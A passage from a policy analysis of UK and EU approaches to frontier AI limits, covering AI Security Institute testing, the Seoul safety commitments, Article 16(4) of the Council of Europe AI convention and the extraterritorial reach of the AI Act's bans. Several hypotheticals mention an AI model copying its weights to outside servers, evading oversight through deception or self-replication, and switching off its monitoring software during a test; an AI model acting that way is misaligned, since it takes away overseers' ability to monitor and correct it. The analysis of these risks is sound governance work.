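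Ministers had a good argument for testing AI inside government. Nobody outside the companies could verify their test results, and tests for some weapons risks require secret knowledge that only states hold.

The institute had no legal powers. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It depended on companies' pledges to give it priority access to their models. It would not certify any model as safe, because ministers doubted that the available techniques could justify doing so. If its staff found a dangerous ability, they would talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies.

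By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had released its testing software for anyone to use, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It had also published results on cyber-attack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous behaviour, though these came from models that were already publicly available. Opinio Juris' commentary *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) reports that seven other countries had set up institutes by late 2025, and describes the UK's as the only well-resourced one.

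### The argument for testing before legislating

The government defended its choice at greatest length in its February 2024 reply to the consultation on the white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Together with Sunak's speech and Camrose's evidence to the Lords, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody yet understands what the most capable models can do. Developers themselves do not always know before they test. Camrose called AI a technology "fully understood by precisely nobody".
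2. A law written too early is likely to be a bad one. It could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly, or stifle innovation. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".
3. Voluntary testing can start at once and supplies the missing knowledge. It also keeps the companies cooperative, whereas legislation takes a long time.
4. Governments should therefore test first, and legislate once they know what the law needs to do.

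Speed is the strongest argument for the UK's choice of testing. AISI had begun testing by February 2024, about 18 months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect and two and a half years before the European Commission could enforce them. British testers, but no European ones, would have examined a dangerous model released in 2024.

The claim that nobody understands the technology is more doubtful, at least as a reason not to legislate. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's speech. He pointed to years of research that explained how AI works and mapped its main social and ethical risks. This reply is stronger on discrimination and privacy than on whether the next model will be able to design a pathogen, the kind of risk Sunak had most in mind.

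But the government's own paper weakens the claim. Officials proposed that any future law should apply only above "dynamic thresholds", which would combine the computing power used in training with tests of capability in risky areas. They judged that together these could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for now. They also proposed updating the thresholds as the technology changed, which partly answers the worry that laws would go out of date. Ministers evidently knew enough to decide which developers a law should cover, though they were less sure what it should require those developers to do.

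Sunak also described the refusal to rush into regulation as "a point of principle", because Britain would always have a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation. This reason does not depend on the science being immature, so more evidence might outweigh the presumption but would not remove it.

The February 2024 paper conceded much of the case for binding rules. It accepted that existing regulators could struggle to enforce their rules against the developers of the most powerful models, that commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary promises would become much harder to police as more firms built such models. It predicted that every country would eventually need binding rules, so the UK's disagreement with the EU was largely about when to introduce them.

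In early 2024, the UK government postponed a decision on capability limits without rejecting them. It said the voluntary phase would help build consensus on whether any conditions would justify pausing the development of specific systems. Its list of unresolved questions included when such a pause might be necessary and whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on publishing a model's weights.

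### Testing without a rule for failure

Suppose AISI tests a model a month before release and finds that it can copy its own weights to an outside server and run there. The institute tells the developer and ministers. The developer might fix the problem, delay the release, or go ahead on schedule because a rival is about to launch something similar. Under the voluntary arrangement, the government could not stop the release, and the developer could give the testers less access next time.

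Critics of the UK's approach therefore argued that testing is not enough unless someone has decided what happens when a model fails. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, made this case in 2024. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute supported investment in testing but wanted comprehensive legislation behind it, including powers for regulators to scrutinise models and possibly to block unsafe releases. The institute was still making much the same criticism in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

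At the Lords hearing in November 2023, the Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a business would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that existing penalties would apply if the business was breaking an existing rule. If it was not, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence" that the government needed to regulate quickly. He said he had no philosophical objection to legislation and suspected that binding requirements would inevitably come at some point, but that there was no timetable.

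This is a serious answer, because the threat of a law can make companies behave as if it were already in force. But the threat has to be credible, and there was no bill ready to introduce. Waiting to legislate is also too slow for the worst cases. If a company released a model that could spread itself, or published the weights of one that could help a novice make a nerve agent, a law passed a year later would not undo the release.

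The February 2024 paper set out what would persuade ministers to legislate. All of these conditions had to hold:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- the government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
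- it was confident that binding rules would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition

None of the conditions refers to a test result, so a model could score alarmingly high on every AISI test for dangerous abilities without meeting them, as long as ministers trusted the developer to fix the problem. The conditions also favour voluntary measures, which the government could continue until it lost confidence in them, whereas it had to be confident that a law would work before passing one.

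The best defence of the government is that a rule on what happens when a model fails a test needs a pass mark, which the science of testing could not yet supply. AISI had said openly that its tests might miss abilities and that it could not declare a model safe. But such a rule only requires agreement on which findings are unacceptable, not proof of safety, and it is far easier to show that a model has copied itself to another server than to show that it never will. A narrow law covering a few severe and observable behaviours would have missed many dangers, but it would have been fairly hard to get badly wrong. Ministers do not seem to have considered one in public.

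The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to go further. Its AI bill would make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The most important of those commitments came from the Seoul summit.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

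The UK had been working towards this since before Bletchley. At ministers' request, seven developers had published their safety policies ahead of the first summit. An official paper from October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, described a practice of setting risk thresholds in advance, tying safeguards to each, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards were missing. In Seoul the companies turned this practice into a promise. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

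1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them, with examples
3. describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds
4. continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them

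"In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve this, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish a framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Some people present thought this amounted to red lines. Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing organisation METR, used that phrase in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. She welcomed agreement on the point where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Because development could continue with adequate mitigation, these are capability thresholds with a promise to stop as a last resort, rather than red lines.

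Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the international scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley countries had agreed to support, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

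The frameworks that followed support Bengio's point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve of them in December 2025, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had complied. A company that adopted every leading practice in use among its peers would have scored 54%, and the median score was about a third of that. Still, the frameworks gave outsiders a standard to hold the companies to, and the EU's Code of Practice later built on the same method.

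### The ministers' thresholds

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement. China took part in the discussions but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join either, while Mexico and New Zealand did.

The text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that two capabilities could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight through getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval.

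The UK and the EU had both named self-copying models as a potentially severe danger 16 months before campaigners proposed a ban on them in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but neither proposed a ban itself. Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities involved. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the summit in France.

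The governments in effect asked companies for a firmer promise than they were willing to make themselves. The companies had promised to set thresholds at which risk becomes *intolerable*, and to stop if those thresholds were reached. The governments' thresholds would show where risk becomes *severe*, with no consequence attached. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, drew the same distinction in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

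This made some sense, because a government that commits to stopping models above a certain line needs legal powers to do so, and in May 2024 the UK had none designed for the purpose. Measuring where severe risk begins is also a sensible first step towards a limit, but the ministers did not say what the next step would be.

### What the UK and the EU each endorsed

The two governments put their names to the same texts at both summits. None of these texts is legally binding.

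| Text | UK | EU | What it contains on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Host and signatory | Signatory | Recognises possible catastrophic harm; sets no limit |
| Statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Chair and participant | Participant | Plans for testing before and after release; no rule for failure |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Signatory | Signatory | Cooperation between safety institutes; "notes" the companies' commitments |
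| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | Announced them with South Korea; not a party | Not a party | Companies set thresholds and promise to stop in the extreme |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Signatory | Signatory | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |

In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the EU "welcome" their own Statement of Intent on safety science but only "note" the companies' commitments. The UK was much warmer in its publicity, where Sunak said the commitments set "a precedent for global standards". The UK had helped to secure them, and its policy depended on them.

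The EU relied less on the companies' Seoul promises because it had the AI Act. A company that dropped its promises would have embarrassed the British government without breaking any British law made for frontier models. In the EU, the Act's duties on developers would still have applied to that company once they took effect.

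## Bans and moratoria in the Council of Europe AI convention, 2021–2026

On 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on AI. Unlike the texts that the EU and the UK endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul, which had no legal force, the convention would bind its parties once enough of them had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

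Under Article 16(4) of the convention, each party must consider whether it needs a ban or moratorium on certain uses of AI, but the decision is up to that party. A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually lasting until stated conditions are met.

### Who negotiated the treaty

The UK and all 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but the EU itself does not, so the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, had to agree to let the EU join the talks. The EU's ministers authorised negotiations on 21 November 2022, according to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website. The European Commission represented the EU in the talks, in which EU member states also took part, and the UK represented only itself.

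The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty lists eleven other states that took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China. Another 68 observers came from companies and civil society. The drafters took the EU's AI Act into account and also drew on the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's summit.

### From the 2021 paper to the final text

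The work began in a temporary committee on AI, which finished in December 2021 with a paper on possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers took note of the paper and told a new committee to write a binding convention that was "conducive to innovation" and contained "general common principles". A list of prohibited uses, like the one the EU was then debating for the AI Act, would have fit awkwardly with those instructions.

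The new committee planned three readings of its draft. After the second reading, the Council of Europe (2023) published a version on 18 December 2023 that still left governments free to object to any provision. The finished draft reached PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, for an opinion on 20 March 2024. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) reported that the assembly's legal affairs committee welcomed the text and strongly believed that legal regulation was necessary.

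EU negotiators settled the AI Act's bans on 9 December 2023, nine days before the treaty's second-reading draft appeared, and the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, a week before the treaty draft reached the assembly. By the last reading, the Commission already had a list of bans in the Act, so it no longer needed the treaty to create any and had good reason to avoid a clause that clashed with the Act. The UK had just published its February 2024 paper explaining why it would not legislate yet, and a treaty that obliged it to prohibit something would have conflicted with that policy.

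The final clause on bans suits both the EU and the UK because neither has to change its law, but this does not mean that both asked for it. The explanatory report attributes the choices in the text to "the Drafters" as a group. It does not show who proposed the clause, whether the EU or the UK wanted a firmer one, or who insisted on the flexibility over private companies and national security.

### Article 16(4), phrase by phrase

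The treaty's clause on bans and moratoria is a single sentence (Council of Europe, 2024), and almost every phrase in it affects how much it requires.

The convention's clause on bans and moratoria begins "Each Party shall assess the need". The word "shall" obliges parties to make this assessment, but not to adopt a ban or moratorium. The clause sets no deadline or method for the assessment, and a party need not publish its conclusions.

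Each party to the convention assesses the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". Because of the last three words, a government could decide that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights and then respond with a licensing scheme. According to the explanatory report, each party chooses between a ban and something milder. Doing nothing would be harder to defend, because the report also warns that such uses could pose excessive risks unless governments prohibit, limit or otherwise regulate them.

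The measures concern "certain uses of artificial intelligence systems". This wording covers bans on uses such as social scoring, but not limits on AI capabilities. Parties can go further because Article 22 allows wider protection than the convention requires.

Of everything in the documents, the explanatory report's comment on Article 15 comes closest to limiting how a system itself behaves. Article 15 concerns safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The report suggests that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. That would be a useful rule for a system that decides on welfare payments, but it is far from a ban on models that can copy themselves to outside servers.

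The convention's clause on bans and moratoria applies only where a party "considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same use and both comply.

Under Article 16, a government has to assess the need for a ban only once it has concluded that a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that never considers whether a use is incompatible therefore never has to assess a ban. The rest of the article partly closes this gap by requiring parties to have measures for identifying and assessing the risks of AI systems, to apply them throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, to require testing before first use. A government that did this work honestly would find it hard to overlook an obvious abuse.

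The explanatory report advises governments to consider a ban or moratorium only for a use that poses an "unacceptable risk", and notes that they may first look for ways to reduce that risk. It also recommends public consultations, as well as review procedures that let governments lift a ban once the risk has fallen enough or safeguards have become available, or respond to new unacceptable practices.

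Much of this is sensible law-making, but it does not describe a limit that holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. Elsewhere, the explanatory report allows risk assessments to include projected benefits for society as a whole. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a party could be stricter and treat some of its bans as permanent.

### Private companies, security, defence and research

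The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces both declarations.

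If a Norwegian employer used AI to read its staff's emotions during video calls, Article 16(4) would apply once the convention was in force for Norway, because the article is in one of the main chapters. The Norwegian government would have to assess the need for a ban if it considered the practice incompatible with human rights. If a Ukrainian employer did the same, Ukraine would have to address the risk but would not automatically have to consider a ban. According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones, so a code of conduct for employers might be enough. The convention would apply in full to either employer if it were running a welfare office under contract to the state.

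The report states an expectation that governments that chose the looser option would revise their approach as their regulation of the private sector developed, but the treaty sets no deadline for them to move to the stricter option.

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. These activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and civilian uses of AI that also has security purposes.

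A police force that scanned a shopping street for known shoplifters would therefore fall under the convention, while an intelligence agency looking for a foreign spy on the same street probably would not. A search for a terrorist suspect could be covered or exempt, because the convention does not define national security and each government will largely decide for itself what the term includes. This seriously weakens a clause about bans, because governments have the strongest reasons to want intrusive surveillance when they can most easily invoke security.

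The exclusion of defence is simpler and wider. The convention does not cover national defence at all, so it cannot be used to ban autonomous weapons. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, so neither the EU nor the UK would have needed to ask for the exclusion.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an unreleased model switched off its monitoring software during an internal test that affected nobody outside the laboratory, the convention would probably not apply, although parties are supposed to exchange information about significant risks that emerge from research. The exemption would matter more if Article 16(4) covered capabilities, because capability limits are mainly meant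 to stop dangerous models before they reach anyone.

### How the EU would apply the clause

The EU intends to implement the convention through existing law. The decision by which the Council of the EU concluded the convention in April 2026 provides for its implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU's answer to Article 16(4) of the convention is therefore the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act.

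The EU took the stricter option on private companies, declaring that it would use the AI Act to apply the convention's main chapters to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. This was a small concession, because the Act already covered those companies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) opens with the Act rather than the convention and describes the Act as setting a global standard.

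The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs amending. This duty is more demanding than the one in the convention's Article 16(4) because it has a timetable and applies even if no one has first found a use incompatible with human rights. In 2026, while the convention was still not in force, the EU legislated to add a ban on tools that generate non-consensual sexual images.

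The AI Act also has a national security exemption, so the treaty is unlikely to extend the EU's bans to intelligence agencies.

### How the UK would apply it

The UK has no equivalent list of bans. When it signed the convention in September 2024, the Ministry of Justice said that existing laws and measures would be enhanced once the treaty took effect in the UK. It gave the example, reported by the Law Gazette, that parts of the Online Safety Act would better tackle the risk of AI using biased data and producing unfair outcomes. Such a change would help carry out the convention's articles on discrimination, but it has little to do with bans.

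In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked in the House of Lords whether the UK should now champion binding obligations and when it would ratify the convention. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, gave no date. She said the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and gave states broad discretion over how to implement it, including through "sector-led regulation" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

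The explanatory report confirms her account of the treaty, which creates no new human rights obligations and lets parties rely on existing laws or even non-binding guidance. But her answer also shows how the UK could ratify without adding any prohibitions. Ministers could ask each regulator to look for AI uses in its field that are incompatible with human rights, conclude that data protection and equality law already deal with them, and treat the assessment as complete.

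The UK has not said how it will cover private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no British declaration, and the treaty allows the UK to wait until ratification to make one. Lloyd's emphasis on discretion and existing regulators suggests that the UK will choose "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did, though a government could also use sector regulators to apply the treaty's main chapters to companies.

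The EU and the UK could treat live facial recognition by police very differently under Article 16(4). The EU prohibits it, with some exceptions. The UK could decide that the technology is compatible with human rights if police forces follow suitable safeguards, in which case the article would not require it to consider a ban. If the UK thought some uses went too far, it could restrict them through guidance. Both would have complied with the article, even though police in London could carry out searches that would be illegal in Paris.

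### Signature and ratification

The EU, the UK and the United States all signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June 2026.

The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, about 20 months after signing it. The UK has not ratified it. In January 2026 Lloyd praised the convention as an attempt to establish "a clear international baseline" for AI. Clement-Jones quoted that remark back to the government in February when he asked for a ratification date (Hansard, 2026). His question in June was at least the second that year. ECNL, a civil society group, had already urged ministers to speed up in *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), its submission to a parliamentary inquiry on AI and human rights.

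The treaty is not in force as of December 2026. It takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, the day after the database's count, it would not take effect until 1 February 2027.

The treaty still needs ratifications from three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state, and its 27 countries are not currently due to join the treaty individually. Of the other 19 Council of Europe members, 15 have signed. Several are very small, including Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The UK is the most populous of the 15, and its ratification would count as one of the three.

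A dispute over how many votes the EU gets could change these plans. Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret it and consider amendments. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories joined and every other party had one vote, the EU would outvote the other 20 combined.

The parties must agree on the conference's rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so any one of them could block the rules. If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Council of the EU wants the Commission to propose that member states join individually alongside the EU. The UK has a practical reason to ratify early, because a government that joins after the parties settle the rules will have had no say in the EU's voting weight when the conference interprets clauses such as Article 16(4).

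### Is an optional ban a red line?

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether to forbid any uses of AI. A party meets this duty once it has made the assessment, whatever it concludes. The clause itself names no forbidden use, so it does not set a red line.

The clause is arguably still useful to people who want red lines. It puts bans into a binding treaty as a legitimate response to some uses of AI, and governments as wary of AI regulation as Britain's have signed the treaty. The treaty allows reservations only about the internal structure of federal states, so no party can join and opt out of Article 16(4).

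Other articles give the clause some support by requiring each party to have one or more independent bodies that oversee compliance. Each party must also report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and companies. An MP or campaign group could use those reports to ask why the government had never assessed a particular use of AI. In the UK the pressure would be political rather than legal, because British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has written it into domestic law.

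The reviews are a weaker argument than supporters might hope. The explanatory report recommends that a government review bans it has already adopted, partly so that it can reverse them. Article 16(4) itself does not require a government that has decided against a ban to reconsider after a fixed period, and the reporting article does not specifically require a government to report which bans it considered.

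The convention may not stop a government from removing a ban. If the EU decided to let employers use emotion recognition again, opponents could cite Article 16(4), and the EU would have to explain itself to the other parties. But it could argue that new safeguards had made the practice compatible with human rights, or that "other appropriate measures" were now enough. If another party disagreed, the treaty provides for negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice, but neither side has to accept a court's jurisdiction. A party can also leave the convention with between three and four months' notice.

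Existing human rights law may be a firmer obstacle than the AI convention. If an AI use is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, the states bound by that convention must already prevent it, and people can take them to the European Court of Human Rights if they don't. The AI convention adds procedures for finding such uses before someone has to bring a case. These procedures are useful for discrimination or surveillance, where there is an identifiable victim and a right to invoke, but less useful for a model that might one day escape its developer's control.

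The parties could still agree on common bans later. The preamble in an early Council of Europe draft allowed for "further binding or non-binding instruments" for particular sectors. The final preamble is looser, allowing for further instruments on "specific issues", so states that wanted a shared ban on social scoring, for example, could negotiate an additional treaty among themselves.

Adding the same ban to the convention itself would be much harder. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the UK would have a veto once it had ratified. Even if adopted, the ban would not bind China, which took no part in the negotiations and can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

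## How the EU has promoted its AI bans abroad, 2024–2026

The Framework Convention does not require its parties to ban any AI practices, so the EU needed other ways to get foreign governments to adopt its list of prohibited practices. It wanted influence abroad. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission describes the law as the first legal framework on AI and says it "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

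The EU can apply its AI bans to foreign companies that sell in the European market and require countries that want to join the EU to adopt them. It can also raise the bans in partnerships and trade talks, or argue for them at the UN and the G7. Foreign legislators can also copy them on their own initiative.

EU law extends the Article 5 bans themselves abroad through the first two routes. In diplomacy, EU officials mostly promoted "trustworthy" and "risk-based" AI and rarely mentioned the bans.

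### Foreign suppliers

The bans apply to any company that sells or supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. They can also apply when the system never enters the EU. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Act covers operators outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it.

Suppose a Canadian company sells software that infers employees' emotions from their voices. If a call centre in Madrid uses it on its staff, both the call centre and the supplier break Article 5 of the AI Act. The Act still applies if the call centre tries to avoid the ban by having a contractor in India run the software on its recordings, because managers in Madrid use the resulting scores. But if the Canadian company sells the same software to a call centre in Toronto, EU law does not apply.

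The EU's bans do not apply to foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police or courts under an international agreement, provided they offer adequate safeguards. A foreign police force could therefore probably run a search that would be illegal in the EU and give the result to European police, who would still have to follow their own rules when using it.

Enforcement is difficult when a company has no office or assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold facial recognition searches to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. These fines were imposed under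 data protection law, but a regulator fining Clearview for face-scraping under Article 5 of the AI Act would face the same problem.

Companies may also apply EU rules voluntarily outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the bloc's borders the "Brussels Effect". Vanhoonacker and colleagues list the AI Act among the laws that gave rise to the idea, but they regard the EU's global role as an open question because of great-power rivalry.

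The effect is strongest when selling one product worldwide costs less than making a separate version for Europe. This is often true of data protection systems, but much less often of the practices in Article 5. For example, a software company can switch off emotion recognition for its European customers and leave it on for everyone else.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which contain no red lines, may change more behaviour abroad than its bans do. A developer normally trains one model for all its markets, so the tests and safeguards it adopts to satisfy the EU's AI Office can also protect users in Brazil or Japan.

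### Exporting what is banned at home

The Act does much less to stop European companies from supplying banned systems abroad. Article 5 prohibits "the placing on the market, putting into service or use" of the listed systems, in the wording of the Bundesnetzagentur. The Act defines the first two as taking place in the EU, so it allows a company in Lyon to build a social-scoring system and sell it to a government on another continent. The ban on use might still apply if the company ran the system itself for a foreign client, because the Act covers users based in the EU.

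The European Parliament tried to stop companies in the EU from selling the systems listed in Article 5 abroad. Its position of June 2023 would have extended the AI Act to these sales, but negotiators dropped the extension before the deal in December.

Amnesty International objected as soon as that deal was announced. It argued that the EU was applying a double standard by letting European companies profit from technology that the EU itself considered an impermissible threat to human rights. Amnesty had already reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology, including tools for facial and emotion recognition, to buyers in China.

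The usual reply is that exports fall under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which controls goods with both civilian and military or security uses. A company needs a licence to export cyber-surveillance technology if its national authorities have told it that the buyer may use the technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that knows of such a use must report it to the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. Under the Commission's October 2024 guidelines, these rules cover facial and emotion recognition in some circumstances.

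This answers only part of the objection. The rules cover technology specially designed for covert surveillance, but a government may score its citizens openly. An employer monitoring its staff's moods is not an obvious case of internal repression either. A licence requirement also lets national officials decide whether to allow each sale, whereas Article 5 removes that choice inside the EU.

On 20 May 2026, the European Parliament adopted *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, a resolution on AI and trade asking the Commission to propose a targeted revision of the Dual-Use Regulation. Its members evidently thought the existing controls were inadequate, and wanted the regulation to deal more fully with advanced AI that other countries might use for security, surveillance or defence. They did not repeat the 2023 demand to extend Article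 5 to exports.

A defender of the Act could also argue that other governments are entitled to decide what their citizens may buy, and that Chinese or American suppliers would replace any European company that withdrew. The second argument is probably right about emotion recognition, which many companies sell. But it is a cost-benefit argument, and those are poorly suited to a practice that the EU describes as a violation of its values.

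The EU has previously banned exports of goods that buyers could presumably find elsewhere. Its Anti-Torture Regulation bans the export of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs. That regulation rests on the EU's powers over trade, whereas most of the AI Act rests on its internal-market powers, so an export ban for the systems in Article 5 of the Act would probably need a separate law. There is no obvious legal obstacle to passing one.

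The gap also weakens the EU's diplomacy, because an EU official who asked another government to ban social scoring would have to explain why a European company could still sell that government social scoring software.

### Countries that want to join the EU

A country that joins the EU must adopt all EU law, apart from any exceptions or delays it negotiates. For candidates such as Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, this includes Article 5 of the AI Act, with its exact wording and exceptions. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are not candidates but are in a similar position. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most single-market law to them, and the EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA.

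Accession is by far the EU's strongest route for spreading its bans, but it depends more on the appeal of membership than on what governments think of the bans. A government could find Article 5 too strict and still adopt it to gain access to the EU market. The deadline is also distant, since a candidate doesn't have to apply the law fully until it joins.

Some countries could adopt parts of it sooner. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*, which the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published on 5 June 2025, describes a "gradual integration" of candidate countries into the Digital Single Market. It gives the example of mobile roaming, where Ukraine and Moldova put the relevant EU rules into national law and in return were on their way to the same terms as member states.

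The strategy does not offer the same bargain for AI, although the EU could give early access to some European programme in exchange for early adoption of the bans. Its plans for candidates and neighbouring countries cover cybersecurity, disinformation, digital identity and investment in networks. Candidates will eventually have to adopt Article 5, but the EU did not make this a priority.

### Partnerships and trade agreements

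The June 2025 strategy, the EU's main plan for digital diplomacy, describes a large network of partners. The EU had Trade and Technology Councils (regular meetings of ministers) with the United States and India. It had digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and less formal dialogues with Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Australia and the Western Balkans. It had also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement with South Korea in March 2025 and signed one with Singapore that May.

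The main text of the strategy does not mention the AI Act, its Article 5 bans or red lines. Its stated aims for AI are to attract investment, establish a "global level playing field for trustworthy AI" and promote good governance. The concrete plans are mostly about computing. The EU would support AI Factories (public centres that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers) in trusted partner countries, connect them to its own, and share models for projects in areas such as healthcare and climate.

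The omission is striking because the strategy includes plans to promote other EU digital laws abroad, but no equivalent plan for the AI Act. It names the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and promises that the EU will continue to promote "its regulatory approach and its underlying principles". The EU planned regional events on online safety and free expression for foreign legislators and regulators. It would also explore mutual recognition with partners for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

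The EU did not make a public case for Article 5 in the strategy, possibly because the document was mainly about competitiveness. It opens with the economic advantage of countries that master AI, cites the productivity gap with the United States, and lists global governance as the last of its three objectives. Promoting bans on surveillance and manipulation would not help sell European technology. Officials may still have discussed Article 5 with foreign regulators in private, since the strategy mentions new networks of regulators on AI.

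The trade agreements do even less to promote the bans. According to the strategy, they protect consumers online, give companies legal certainty, and remove unjustified barriers to digital trade, including those to moving data across borders. None of this requires a partner to prohibit an AI practice.

In the Parliament's more ambitious resolution of May 2026, MEPs asked the Commission to include cooperation on AI regulation in every future digital trade agreement. They also wanted agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. This matters for Article 5 because trade agreements often forbid governments to demand a company's source code. A regulator who cannot inspect a scoring system may struggle to prove that a family's low score came from its social media posts.

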